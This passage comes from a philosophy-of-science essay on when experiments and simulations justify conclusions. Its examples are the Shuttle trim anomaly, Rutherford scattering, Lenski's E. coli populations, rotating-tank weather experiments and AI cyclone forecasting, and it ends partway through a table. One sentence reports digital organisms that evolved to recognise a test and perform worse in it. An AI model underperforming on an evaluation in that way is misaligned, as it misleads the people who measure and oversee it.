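where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The averaged equations contain τ but provide no way to calculate it. A *turbulence model* is a rule for filling it in. The commonest kind assumes that eddies act like extra viscosity:

τ = μₜ·dU/dy

Here dU/dy is how quickly the average speed U rises with distance y from the surface, and μₜ is the *eddy viscosity*. Ordinary viscosity is a property of air, but μₜ depends on the flow and varies from place to place, and the model needs further equations to estimate it. Researchers choose the constants in those equations to match measurements of simple flows, such as the flow along a flat plate.

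Anyone who uses such a model makes several assumptions. One is that the drag from the eddies depends on how the average speed varies at the same spot, although real eddies also carry the effects of what happened upstream. Another is that constants fitted to simple flows also suit a wing, including places where the air breaks away from the surface. The air in a tunnel forms its own eddies, so the tunnel's operators don't need these assumptions.

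Programmers may also have to specify where the flow becomes turbulent. *A Comparison of Hypersonic Vehicle Flight and Prediction Results* (Iliff and Shafer, 1995) describes a slender cone called SWERVE, which Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, flew three times between 1979 and 1985. Before the third flight, engineers assumed that the layer of air next to the cone would be smooth at Mach 14 and turbulent at Mach 8. In flight it was turbulent at Mach 12 and smooth at Mach 8. The program could calculate the heating for either kind of flow, but someone had to find out which kind occurred. A computation that assumed smooth flow throughout did not match the temperatures measured by the cone's sensors. When the engineers entered the pattern seen in flight, the computed temperatures matched very well.

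How much these assumptions matter depends on the flow. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held workshops in which many teams compute the flow around the same aircraft and compare their results with each other and with wind tunnel measurements. The teams generally agree well on drag in cruise, when the air follows the surface of the wing. They agree much less when the flaps are down and the wing is close to stalling, because the result then depends on where the air separates from the wing. Programs that compute the larger eddies and model only the small ones tend to do better near stall, but they require much more computation.

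*Wind Tunnel Testing*, a chapter in an aerodynamics textbook, lists separated flow, the onset of turbulence and unsteady flow as areas where computation is still limited. Engineers use computers and wind tunnels together, checking and calibrating the programs against tunnel measurements. The chapter mentions that some critics in the 1980s expected computers to replace wind tunnels.

### The body flap on the first flight

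The first flight of the Space Shuttle, in April 1981, reversed the usual roles. The tunnels missed an effect that a computation later reproduced.

The Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle, re-entered the atmosphere belly first with its nose raised about 40 degrees. A hinged panel under the engines, called the body flap, helped hold it at that angle. Lowering the flap into the airflow pushed the tail up and the nose down. Engineers had predicted how far to lower it mainly from more than 27,000 hours of wind tunnel tests.

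At very high speed, the Shuttle's nose pitched up more strongly than engineers had predicted, and the body flap went down to about 16 degrees to compensate. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) reports that this was twice the deflection thought necessary, which implies a prediction of about 8 degrees. The flap could deflect at most 22.5 degrees, so it could not have corrected an error twice as large by itself.

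The error in the forces was small. Above Mach 10, the air's push effectively acted at a point further forward than predicted, by at most 0.7 percent of the Orbiter's length, or about 9 inches. But a small shift matters on a craft that has to balance at a fixed angle, and this one was well outside the margin of error the engineers had allowed.

Over the years, researchers proposed several causes. The high Mach number might have changed the pressures on the body. The thin air at high altitude might have caused unusually high drag on the nose, or formed a thick boundary layer that shielded the flap from the airflow. Or the air might have become so hot that its properties changed.

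Brauckmann and colleagues tested these explanations with steel models about 5 and 10 inches long in five wind tunnels at NASA's Langley Research Center. At Mach 6, raising the Reynolds number made the flap more effective, because the air stayed attached to more of it, but hardly changed the body's own tendency to pitch up. Going from Mach 6 to Mach 10 raised the nose only slightly. Neither effect could explain what had happened in flight.

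### Hot air, helium and a heavy gas

The ordinary tunnels did not reproduce the energy of the flow. The Orbiter was travelling at nearly 7 kilometres per second when the flap was at 16 degrees, so each kilogram of air it met had about 24 million joules of kinetic energy relative to the craft. Splitting all the oxygen molecules in a kilogram of air into atoms takes only about 3.6 million joules.

A wind tunnel can reach a high Mach number with far less energy than flight, because it expands the air until it is very cold, and sound travels slowly in cold air. In Langley's Mach 10 tunnel, the air starts at about 1,000 kelvin and speeds up to only about 1.4 kilometres per second, which gives it 1 million joules per kilogram. That is too little energy to split the air's molecules, even when the Mach number matches the one in flight.

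Splitting molecules changes the relation between a gas's energy and its pressure, which we can write as

p = (γ − 1)ρe

where e is the internal energy per kilogram and γ is about 1.4 in ordinary air. When some of the energy goes into breaking molecules apart, less remains to produce pressure, and γ falls. The NASA researchers computed that at Mach 24 it fell to 1.3 just behind the shock wave ahead of the Orbiter, and to about 1.14 near the belly.

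The hot gas is also denser, which makes up for most of the loss along the front of the belly. But over the last fifth of the craft, the belly curves away from the stream and the air expands. Because γ is low, the pressure drops further than it would in cold air. The Orbiter is also at its widest there, so the tail lost a good deal of support and the nose pitched up.

To compute this, the program tracked seven components of the air: molecular oxygen, atomic oxygen, molecular nitrogen, atomic nitrogen, nitric oxide, its charged form, and free electrons. It calculated how quickly they reacted as they moved through the flow. The researchers also ran it at Mach 24 with γ fixed at 1.4, which in effect switched the chemistry off. The pressures along the belly were then similar to those computed for the Mach 10 tunnel. This comparison, which nobody could run on a real Orbiter, showed that most of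 the change came from the chemistry and not from the higher Mach number.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in tunnels with other gases. Helium can flow at Mach 20 without heating, which allowed a close match to the flight's Mach and Reynolds numbers. But helium's γ, 1.67, differs from the hot air's more than cold air's does, and the model's nose pitched down compared with flight. Tetrafluoromethane, a heavy gas, has a γ of about 1.15 behind the shock. The tunnel that used it ran at only Mach 6 but reproduced the effect.

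The table gives the extra nose-up moment as a dimensionless coefficient. The computed change is the difference between tunnel and flight conditions, and the heavy-gas change is the difference between tunnel tests in air and in the heavy gas.

| | Flap at 0 degrees | Flap at about 16 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, compared with prediction | – | 0.03 |
| Computation with chemistry | 0.040 | 0.028 |
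| Heavy gas | 0.029 | 0.027 |

With the flap lowered, all three agree closely. With the flap level, the computed change is noticeably larger than the heavy-gas one. In the computation, the flap works better in flight than in a tunnel, so lowering it offsets part of the extra pitch-up. But an analysis of the early flights had concluded that the flap worked about as well as predicted. Brauckmann and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, so the computation may have reached the right total partly through errors that cancelled. The close match with the flap down supports the cause of the pitch-up more strongly than it supports every detail of the computed flow.

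*Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) reports that computed forces and moments for the complete Orbiter came within 5 percent of the flight values, and flap angles within 10 percent. For a flap angle of 16 degrees, that is an error of at most 1.6 degrees, compared with about 8 degrees in the original prediction.

These results came more than a decade after the flight, when the researchers already knew the answer, so they are weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. But nobody added the chemistry as an adjustable factor to make the numbers fit. The heavy-gas tests and later European tests with hot air also supported the explanation independently. In *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight*, Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues compared an ordinary Mach 10 tunnel with one that briefly heats air enough to split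 its oxygen molecules. The difference between the two again pointed to hot-air chemistry, and pressure measurements at the rear of the belly confirmed it.

A computation can therefore do better than a tunnel if people understand the process that the tunnel leaves out and can add it to the program. NASA had studied hot-air effects in 1974, and the calculations had correctly suggested an extra nose-up push. But the programs of the time couldn't handle the Orbiter's full shape, and the engineers didn't trust the results enough to change their prediction. They widened its margin of error instead, but not by enough.

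When engineers can't yet model the missing process well, they can use flight data to correct their predictions, as they did after another surprise on the same flight. During the first banking turn, at Mach 24, the Orbiter swung sideways about twice as far as predicted. Iliff and Shafer trace this to the small jets that helped steer it. At high altitude the air separated from the tops of the wings, and the exhaust from the jets spread into the separated region and pushed on the craft. The tunnel tests had not covered such high Mach numbers or such thin air. Engineers estimated the jets' real effect from the flight data, put it into their flight simulator and changed the commands for the turn on the next flight.

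### What justifies a simulation

The Shuttle case fits Winsberg's view that people trust a simulation because of what they know about building models of the target, and an experiment because of what they know about the sample. His examples of model-building knowledge include eddy viscosity, a computational trick with a good record. Another is the assumption that a river's flow always stays close to a steady state, which is only as reliable as the programmer's intuition about that river. The Shuttle computation also depended on knowledge of chemistry.

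Experimenters also use models, but for a different purpose. An engineer running a wind tunnel needs to know how its walls and the rod holding the small steel Orbiter disturb the flow. That knowledge supports internal validity by showing that the measurement is right about the steel Orbiter. In a simulation, knowledge of how to build models must also support external validity. The programmer argues that the result holds for the real Orbiter because the program includes the right processes.

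Before the first flight, the case for using wind tunnels depended on the cold air in them being the same kind of gas as the air around the Orbiter. This was true enough at Mach 6, but at Mach 24 the category "air" was too coarse because much of the gas near the Orbiter's belly was no longer made of the same molecules. The engineers had to know something about the target to find this out, which reduces the advantage of treating it as a black box.

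The heavy-gas tests were similar to the flight in both concrete and abstract ways. The similarity was concrete in that the gas really did flow, form a shock and expand under the model's tail, as the air did around the Orbiter, without anyone having to calculate how. But tetrafluoromethane did not split as the hot air did. It imitated the effect of that chemistry only by having a similar γ, and someone had to know that γ mattered and roughly what value it took in flight. This part of the similarity was abstract, and trust in it depended on a model of the target. Such hybrids may be fairly common in engineering, where people often reproduce some processes and imitate others, although Winsberg, who allows for hybrids, expects them to be rare.

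He also argues that experiments come first in the growth of knowledge, even though they are not always the better guide. People come to trust a way of building models only after testing it against experiments and observations. A simulation depends on that trust, so it can't ordinarily be the crucial test of the theory it is based on. If the Shuttle simulation had not matched the flight data, engineers would have kept the data and looked for a mistake in the simulation.

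## Gold foil and laboratory bacteria as samples of a kind

The Shuttle case shows that a simulation can predict better than an experiment, but the comparison was uneven because the people who ran the successful simulation already had the flight data and understood hot air well. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that when experimenters and simulators start with the same knowledge, an experiment on a sample can have an advantage in principle. Her main example comes from the research that led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus.

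### Alpha particles that came back

Alpha particles are helium atoms without their electrons, and some radioactive substances emit them at great speed. Geiger and Marsden aimed them at metal plates to see whether any came back (*On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles*, 1909). A screen coated with zinc sulphide flashed wherever a particle hit it. A lead plate blocked the direct path from the source to the screen, so particles could reach the screen only by changing direction. Looking through a microscope at one square millimetre of the screen, they counted 67 flashes a minute with a gold plate and 3.4 with an aluminium one.

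They then used stacks of thin gold foil instead of a plate. The count rose as they added foils, which showed that the particles turned back inside the metal and not just at its surface. In a separate measurement on platinum, about 1 particle in 8,000 came back.

Physicists knew that atoms contain light, negatively charged electrons and have no charge overall, so atoms also had to contain positive charge. They didn't know where it was, but J. J. Thomson supposed that it filled a sphere evenly. If the sphere is as large as the atom, the charge is too thinly spread to deflect a fast alpha particle by much. A particle crossing the foil would meet about 1,000 atoms, but their small pushes would mostly cancel. Live Science's *What is the 'Gold Foil Experiment'?* gives the chance of a particle bouncing back from such atoms as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

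Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, worked out what would happen if the charge sat at the centre of the atom instead. Let b be the distance from the centre at which a particle aimed straight at it would stop and turn back. If the particle's line of flight misses the centre by a distance p, the particle turns through an angle φ, where

cot(φ/2) = 2p/b

For a turn of 90 degrees, cot(φ/2) is 1, so the particle has to pass within b/2 of the centre. Rutherford used the way gold spread a beam at small angles to estimate that the central charge was about 100 times that of an electron. This makes b about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² centimetres, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the atom's radius. Each atom is therefore a target with an area of π(b/2)², or 9 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A gold foil 0.00004 centimetres thick has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ atoms behind every square centimetre of its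 surface. Multiplying the target area by this number of atoms gives the share of particles that should turn through more than 90 degrees, about 1 in 45,000.

| | Share of particles turned back |
|---|---|
| Calculated, charge spread through the atom | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Calculated, charge at the centre | 1 in 45,000 |
| Measured, gold foil | 1 in 20,000 |

The measured share is Rutherford's figure for particles deflected by an average of 90 degrees, so it isn't exactly comparable with the calculated shares. But only the calculation for an atom with a central charge gives a share of the right size.

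The measurement alone did not settle the matter, because Thomson's atom could also turn particles back if its positive sphere was tiny. Rutherford also couldn't say whether the central charge was positive or negative. Geiger and Marsden (1913) later tested the theory in more detail, counting over 100,000 flashes. According to Rutherford's formula, about 3,000 times as many particles should reach the same area of screen at 15 degrees as at 150 degrees. For gold they found about 4,000 times as many, a difference they judged to be within experimental error.

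### A programmer who knows no more

Imagine a programmer in 1909 with unlimited computing power and the same knowledge as Geiger and Marsden. The programmer can enter the mass and charge of an alpha particle, the thickness of the foil and the law of force between charges. But to calculate the particle's path through a gold atom, the programmer also needs to know where the atom's positive charge is.

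The distribution of charge in the atom determines the result, so if the programmer picked it arbitrarily, the result would be arbitrary too. Running the program once for each theory would give the first two rows of the table but no reason to prefer either theory. Roush points out that Thomson and Rutherford did much the same when they calculated the consequences of their theories by hand. The programmer could also choose whichever distribution matched the measured flashes, but only if someone had already done the experiment. Geiger and Marsden didn't have to choose a distribution, because the atoms in their gold foil already had one.

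The account of experiment in Beisbart's *Are computer simulations experiments?* (2017) explains the difference. An experimenter intervenes on a system and observes how that same system reacts. The programmer never observes any gold, so the program can only model a possible experiment.

Roush limits her claim to definite questions about the actual world, such as how gold foil scatters alpha particles. It doesn't cover simulations that people use to explore what is possible or to design something. She also assumes that the experimenter and the programmer have equal knowledge and enough skill. The experiment is then superior under two conditions:

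1. The answer depends on something unknown, which nobody needs to know in order to see that the experiment has answered the question.
2. The sample and the target belong to the same kind, and membership of that kind is a good reason to expect them to share the unknown feature.

The gold foil meets the first condition because a flash shows where a particle went, whatever the structure of the atom. Roush describes the foil as a few atoms thick. It was hundreds of times thicker than that, but her argument doesn't depend on the thickness.

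If nothing unknown affects the answer, a simulation is just as good as an experiment. But a programmer always needs to know more than an experimenter to answer the same question, so Roush calls simulation "always one step behind". Her example is protein folding. When she wrote, instruments couldn't follow every atom as a protein folded, so researchers computed the intermediate shapes from approximate forces. They trusted the results because the same programs gave folding rates and final shapes that matched experiments. With better instruments, they could have watched the protein fold without modelling the forces.

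Roush's comparison is fair even though the programmer lacks the deciding fact and so can't compute with it, because the experimenter lacks the same fact and still gets the answer. Guala called this advantage of experiments black-boxing.

### Same kind or same stuff

Guala and Morgan hold that black-boxing works because the sample and target are made of the same material. Roush rejects this explanation. A rubber ball and a rubber tyre share their material but don't behave alike. Overall similarity is no better a guide. Green jadeite looks much more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is the better sample for learning green jadeite's density because the two are the same mineral.

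On Roush's view, the inference from one piece of gold to another was justified because gold is a *natural kind*, a class whose members share many properties, including ones nobody has discovered yet. Chemical elements are the best examples. Apart from differences between isotopes, any two gold atoms share all the properties that don't depend on their surroundings.

The step from gold to all atoms required measurements of seven other metals and a theoretical model, as well as the gold results. Geiger and Marsden had measured eight metals in all, and their counts for gold and aluminium differed by a factor of about twenty. Rutherford's theory predicted that the count from a thick plate would be proportional to the atomic weight raised to the power 1.5. When he divided each count by that quantity, the results for all eight metals lay within about 11 percent of their average.

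Manufactured things can also form kinds. Because a factory makes all tyres of one model the same way, a tester can drive on a few and predict how the rest will grip, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret. But a kind can be too broad for the question. Human livers don't all respond to a drug the same way, so a medical trial may need a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis.

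This objection is strong against "same stuff" but weak against concrete similarity, which already requires the object and target to be of the same kind at the right level of detail. Roush goes further and allows kinds whose members work by different processes. She imagines aliens made of a different material who have lived among humans for generations and always behaved as humans do. She says a study of behaviour that included them would still apply to humans. That seems right for behaviour we have already compared between aliens and humans. We would have much less reason to rely on the aliens for a new question, such as how humans react to an unfamiliar drug, because the unknown processes that determine the reaction might differ.

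The Shuttle's wind tunnels didn't meet Roush's second condition, because their cold air differed from the air around the Orbiter in the respect that determined the result. So the Shuttle doesn't refute her claim, though it shows that a mistake about kinds can have serious consequences.

### Specimens and how people obtain them

In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy also defend the traditional view that experiments are an especially powerful way to test a theory. They describe such an experiment as the controlled study of a *specimen*, meaning a typical instance of the target. To control the study, the experimenter isolates the specimen from outside influences, changes one thing at a time and repeats the procedure.

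Their example is Isaac Newton's experiment on the colours in sunlight. Newton let a narrow beam through a hole in a shutter and spread it into a spectrum with a prism. A second hole let through only a small part of the spectrum, which passed through a second prism and fell on a screen. When he turned the first prism, a different part of the spectrum went through, and the spot on the screen moved. Light from different parts of the spectrum therefore bent by different amounts, and Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture. He could apply this to sunlight in general because nothing suggested that the light at his window was unusual or that the hole had changed its composition.

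Currie and Levy think it matters how the experimenter obtained the object. A specimen is taken from the world by a procedure that doesn't favour unusual cases, such as random sampling. A programmer instead builds a model and, as Winsberg also argued, has to justify the assumptions behind it, even if the model ends up with the same structure as the target. Programmers have plenty of control but no specimen, unlike astronomers, who have specimens they can't control.

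Control can also make a specimen less typical of its kind, as when laboratories breed animals to be genetically uniform, which makes results easier to repeat. Biologists can measure how much their animals have changed by comparing them with less altered strains. Currie and Levy accept that an experiment supports a theory less strongly when its specimen is no longer typical in the respect that matters.

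Their account explains less about unknown causes than Roush's does, but more about how to check her second condition. It fits sunlight and gold very well but is harder to apply when the target is a process that could occur in many different organisms.

### Twelve flasks and two targets

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell. They let each population evolve in its own flask of the same liquid. By 2010 the populations had passed 50,000 generations. The researchers can freeze bacteria, revive them years later and let them compete with their descendants. Biologists drew two conclusions from these populations, and Parke uses them as her example of one object with two targets.

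In three of the twelve populations, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. One might have expected the rate in a well-adapted population to stay level or fall, because most mutations that matter are harmful. The cause was a change in genes that normally help correct errors in copied DNA. A cell with this fault makes more mutations, and occasionally one of them is useful. *E. coli* in the flasks reproduce by dividing, without mixing their genes, so all the cell's descendants inherit both the useful mutation and the fault, and the fault spreads along with the useful mutation.

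The researchers suggested that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. This inference depends partly on biological kinship. Wild *E. coli* belong to the same species as the bacteria in the flasks, and *Salmonella* are close relatives, which is good reason to expect them to have similar genes for correcting errors. Despite this kinship, the wild bacteria may live in different conditions, and some bacteria exchange genes.

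The other conclusion concerns bursts of change in the fossil record. In one population, the average cell stayed the same size for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 percent over the next 100, and then hardly changed for another 300. The researchers attributed the jumps to rare, useful mutations that spread through the whole population.

A calculation shows why this produces steps. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one cell out of 10 million, and the ratio of mutants to other cells grows by 10 percent each generation. The mutants take about 120 generations to reach 1 percent of the population, and the average cell size barely changes during that time. They then go from 1 percent to 99 percent in fewer than 100 generations, and the average shifts quickly. After that, the average stays level until the next useful mutation spreads.

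Nothing in this calculation is specific to bacteria. The researchers wrote that the explanation could extend to fossils, including those of sexually reproducing species, if natural populations had used up their existing useful variation and new useful mutations were so rare that they arose one at a time. A species can meet both conditions without being related to *E. coli*, so the similarity is abstract, even though the flasks contain living things.

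Currie and Levy see two ways to interpret this case. The bacteria might be specimens of two kinds at once, *E. coli* and evolving populations in general, just as a piece of copper is also a piece of metal. Or they might be specimens of *E. coli* but only a model of the evolution recorded in fossils. The second interpretation seems better because, to apply the result to a fossil species, a biologist has to show that useful mutations were rare in it, just as someone using a computer model would have to. Unlike the computer model, though, the flasks provide evidence that real mutations can be rare enough and useful enough to cause visible steps.

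### Surprise

Morgan's claim that experiments can confound existing theory, while models can only surprise, draws partly on a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. Each student received a card with a price limit for buying or selling, and then bargained freely. The average price was lower, and the number of sales higher, than standard theory predicted. Chamberlin began to doubt whether markets tend towards equilibrium. If the rules had forced students to trade at the predicted price, he could not have found these differences. Morgan therefore warns experimenters against "over-taming" their subjects.

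Parke replies that surprise depends partly on what the researcher knows, so we should look for its source in the object being studied. One source is unexpected behaviour, which both experiments and simulations can produce. In 2007, physicists trying to make a heavy form of magnesium also found aluminium-42, which nobody had expected to exist. In one simulation, digital organisms evolved to recognise a test and perform worse in it. A programmer who wrote every rule may still be unable to foresee the outcome, and large teams build some models that no single member fully understands.

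The other source is a hidden mechanism that was present from the start. Barbara McClintock was studying the patterns on maize when she discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Parke argues that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms of a sort. In the Sugarscape simulation, for example, simple agents move to the nearest rich supply of sugar and consume it. These rules alone turn out to produce migration and unequal wealth.

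But the maize revealed an unknown cause, whereas Sugarscape showed only what followed, unexpectedly, from known rules. A program based on the genetics of the time would not have contained moving genes unless someone had thought to include them. Parke concedes that studies of material systems are arguably much better suited to uncovering mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals, which preserves most of what matters in Morgan's claim.

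Currie (2017), in *The Argument from Surprise*, similarly distinguishes between surprises that come from new observations and surprises that come from putting together things people already knew. The first source is often identified with experiments and the second with simulations. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, extend the debate to thought experiments and theoretical derivations, and use them to question Morgan's distinction.

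We can learn little about whether to believe a result from how surprising it is, since faulty equipment, such as a leaking tank, may also produce a surprising one. As Parke notes, an experimenter who wants to test a hypothesis uses controls to remove sources of surprise.

### Where Roush and Parke disagree

Parke thinks scientists should stop judging a study by whether it is an experiment or a simulation. One of her examples is the angle between chemical bonds when arsenic replaces phosphorus in the backbone of DNA. Chemists know enough about bonding to compute the angle, and an experiment would cost more without adding information. Roush can agree, because no unknown affects the answer, so her first condition fails. Roush also sets aside Wendy Parker's point that a weather simulation can outdo an experiment with the same fluids, since that compares the simulation only with experiments people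 can do.

In these cases, Parke and Roush are answering different questions. Parke asks how much to trust a particular study, given the researchers' knowledge and resources. Roush asks what an experiment contributes when everything else is equal, though she admits that scientists seldom face that choice. An experiment can have the advantage she describes and still be the worse option because it is too small, too crude or impossible to carry out.

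They do conflict over what to do with the labels. Roush thinks that scientists can go on using them as a guide if they remember her conditions. Otherwise, she fears, people will stop asking questions that only an experiment could answer. Her example is smallpox, which was gone by 1980 except for laboratory stocks of the virus. Some people want to destroy the official stocks so that the virus can never escape. But nobody understands the virus well enough to replace it with a computer program, and destroying it would also rule out experiments on questions that nobody has thought of yet. Roush says that this should be considered in the decision, but not that it settles the matter.

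The example is a good argument for keeping samples of things we don't understand, but it doesn't require ranking studies by type. Parke, who also prefers physical samples when people know little, could defend keeping the virus for that reason. Roush better explains why samples are useful, but Parke's advice is better for judging a finished study, because applying Roush's conditions requires looking at the details of the case rather than its label.

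## Weather in a rotating tank and weather in a computer

A computer forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a tank of real fluid does, even though the tank is materially more like the atmosphere. Wendy Parker uses this as a counterexample to Morgan's argument that experiments support stronger conclusions than models because an experiment and the world are made of the same stuff. Roush (2017) tries to answer Parker in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*.

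### A pan of water as a hemisphere

The Sun heats the tropics more than the poles, and the Earth rotates. In 1857 F. Vettin reproduced these two facts on a small scale by placing ice in the middle of a rotating cylinder of air. He used cigar smoke to make the air's motion visible. Ghil, Read and Smith (2010), in *Geophysical flows as dynamical systems*, write that his contemporaries did not see what the experiment had to do with the weather.

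Around 1950 Dave Fultz's group at the University of Chicago began a more systematic series of experiments with a dishpan of water on a rotating table. A heater near the rim represented the equator, and in some runs a cold source in the centre represented the North Pole. The water either circulated almost symmetrically around the centre or formed waves, depending on how fast the table turned. But the dishpan was hard to control, so the results were hard to repeat.

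Raymond Hide, a graduate student at Cambridge who wanted to explain the Earth's magnetic field, built a better apparatus. He put fluid in the ring-shaped gap between two upright cylinders, with warm water around the outer cylinder and cold water inside the inner one, and rotated the apparatus. At low speeds, the fluid rises at the warm wall, flows inward across the top and sinks at the cold wall. The rotation deflects this flow sideways, so it carries heat less directly as the ring turns faster. Above a certain speed, the flow breaks into waves, in which warm fluid rises as it moves inward and cold fluid sinks as it moves outward.

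At first, between two and six regular waves travel around the ring. At higher speeds the waves grow and shrink, or tilt back and forth, in a repeating cycle. At the highest speeds the flow is irregular and looks most like the Earth's atmosphere. The more regular waves resemble those on Mars.

Read, Pérez and colleagues (2015), in *General Circulation of Planetary Atmospheres*, identify the waves in the tank with the process that produces large cyclones in the Earth's middle latitudes. The tank has no clouds, water vapour or sunlight, so such waves can form without them. Theorists had described the instability behind these waves in 1947 and 1949, and the tank produced it in a real fluid, so no one had to approximate the motion.

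Experimenters have also used silicone oil, air and mercury, and nearly all of them found the same few types of flow. The fluid's material therefore matters little for this question. What matters more is a dimensionless number that compares the effect of heating with that of rotation:

Θ = g·α·ΔT·d/(Ω·L)²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, Ω is the rotation rate and L is the distance from warm to cold. For the atmosphere, we can take a temperature difference of 40 degrees, a depth of 10 kilometres and a distance of 10,000 kilometres, so Θ is about 0.03. A ring of water 10 centimetres deep and 10 centimetres wide, with a temperature difference of 10 degrees, has the same Θ if it turns once every 2.3 seconds.

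As with ship models, a second number, the Taylor number, doesn't match. It compares rotation with viscosity and is more than 10²³ times larger for the atmosphere than for the tank. The partial match is enough to reproduce the general type of flow.

### A tank with its own weather

In 1907 the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe hoped that tanks could also be used for forecasting. People knew the equations for the motion of the air but couldn't solve them. Abbe expected meteorologists to build tanks for different regions and seasons, and to run each with the day's conditions. Read and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone ever built one.

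A rotating tank has no clouds, so it can't predict rain. A more basic problem is that tomorrow's weather depends on where today's fronts and storms are. To forecast it with a tank, someone would have to set the water moving in the same pattern as the atmosphere at every depth, and nobody knows how to do this. Without that, the tank still develops waves, but their positions don't match those of the real fronts and storms.

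A closer material match would not help predict tomorrow's weather. A second Earth with the same air, oceans and mountains but different weather today would be an excellent sample for learning how often storms cross the Atlantic in winter, but useless for predicting whether one will arrive tomorrow. This is because black-boxing gives us access to features that members of a kind share, which do not include today's weather.

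Even a good match at the start would not last, because small differences grow in an irregular flow. If the error in the wind doubled every two days, an initial error of 0.5 metres per second would reach 16 metres per second after ten days.

### Calculating from today's weather

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes published a paper on forecasting that Parker, in *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, calls a landmark in meteorology. Such work led to forecasting by measuring the state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. Computers eventually made the calculation fast enough to be useful.

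Because instruments leave large parts of the atmosphere unmeasured, forecasters start from the previous forecast and correct it with new measurements, a procedure called *data assimilation*. Suppose the previous forecast gives 12 degrees at one place, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 14 degrees, with a typical error of 0.5. If we weight each value by one over the square of its error, the thermometer counts four times as much, and the estimate is (12 + 4 × 14)/5 = 13.6 degrees. Real systems do this for the whole atmosphere at once, and a correction in one place also changes the estimates nearby.

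The program then divides the atmosphere into cells and advances the state in short time steps, much as in the calculation of airflow around an aircraft. For each parcel of air it uses

Dv/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω×v + g + F

This equation adds −2Ω×v, the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, to the equation for airflow around an aircraft. F is friction, mostly from eddies too small to compute. Other equations describe heat and moisture.

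Many clouds are much smaller than a cell, so the program needs a rule that estimates their effect from the cell's averages. One simple rule sets the cloudy fraction of a cell to

C = 1 − √((1 − h)/(1 − 0.8))

where h is the relative humidity. The cell has no cloud at 80 percent humidity and is half covered at 95 percent. The figure of 0.8 doesn't come from the laws of motion. Modellers choose such values partly by comparing the results with observations.

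Forecasters also run the program many times from slightly different starting states to see how far the forecasts diverge. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best of these *ensembles*. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that for tropical cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the ensemble's average forecast five days ahead misplaced the storm's centre by 370 kilometres. A rotating tank gives no position for a storm, though an error of 370 kilometres is large for a coastal town.

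Unlike most people who use simulations, weather forecasters find out within days whether each prediction was right. They therefore don't have to rely only on the theory in the program or on the judgement of the people who wrote its rules for clouds.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

The best forecasts of cyclone tracks now come from learned weather models, which don't solve the equations of motion. Each is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes a description of the atmosphere and calculates what conditions will be some hours later, often six. Repeatedly feeding the result back in extends the forecast. During training, a computer adjusts the values to bring the results closer to records of what happened next.

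Most learned weather models still depend on physics indirectly. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its numerical model. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) points out that the accuracy of ERA5 depends on that model's approximations as well as on the observations. In operation, most learned models also start from a state produced by data assimilation.

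Google's model WeatherNext Cyclones has issued public forecasts since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center uses it. Alet and colleagues trained it on ECMWF data and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its average error in a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble, a gain equivalent to about 30 hours of extra warning. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised American numerical model with much finer cells. ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its numerical one since 2025.

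*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared another Google model, FGN, with ECMWF's ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN's location forecasts were better for about 90 percent of the cyclones, but its peak winds were too weak, and those of ECMWF's ensemble were closer to the reference data. One likely reason is that FGN's coarse training data smooth out a cyclone's strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones is also trained on observed winds, which reduces this problem.

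### Removing the strongest storms

A learned model might do well on storms like those in its training data and fail on a stronger one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by withholding strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model that took relatively little compute to train.

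They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the strongest on the usual scale, and a quarter of all the data. To check whether less training data was itself harmful, they made another set by removing a random quarter of the data while keeping all the strong cyclones. Two more sets each left out strong cyclones from only one ocean region.

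The researchers trained five models from different random starting values on each of these sets and on the full data, for a total of 25. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Every model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
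|---|---|
| Nothing | Strengthened fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
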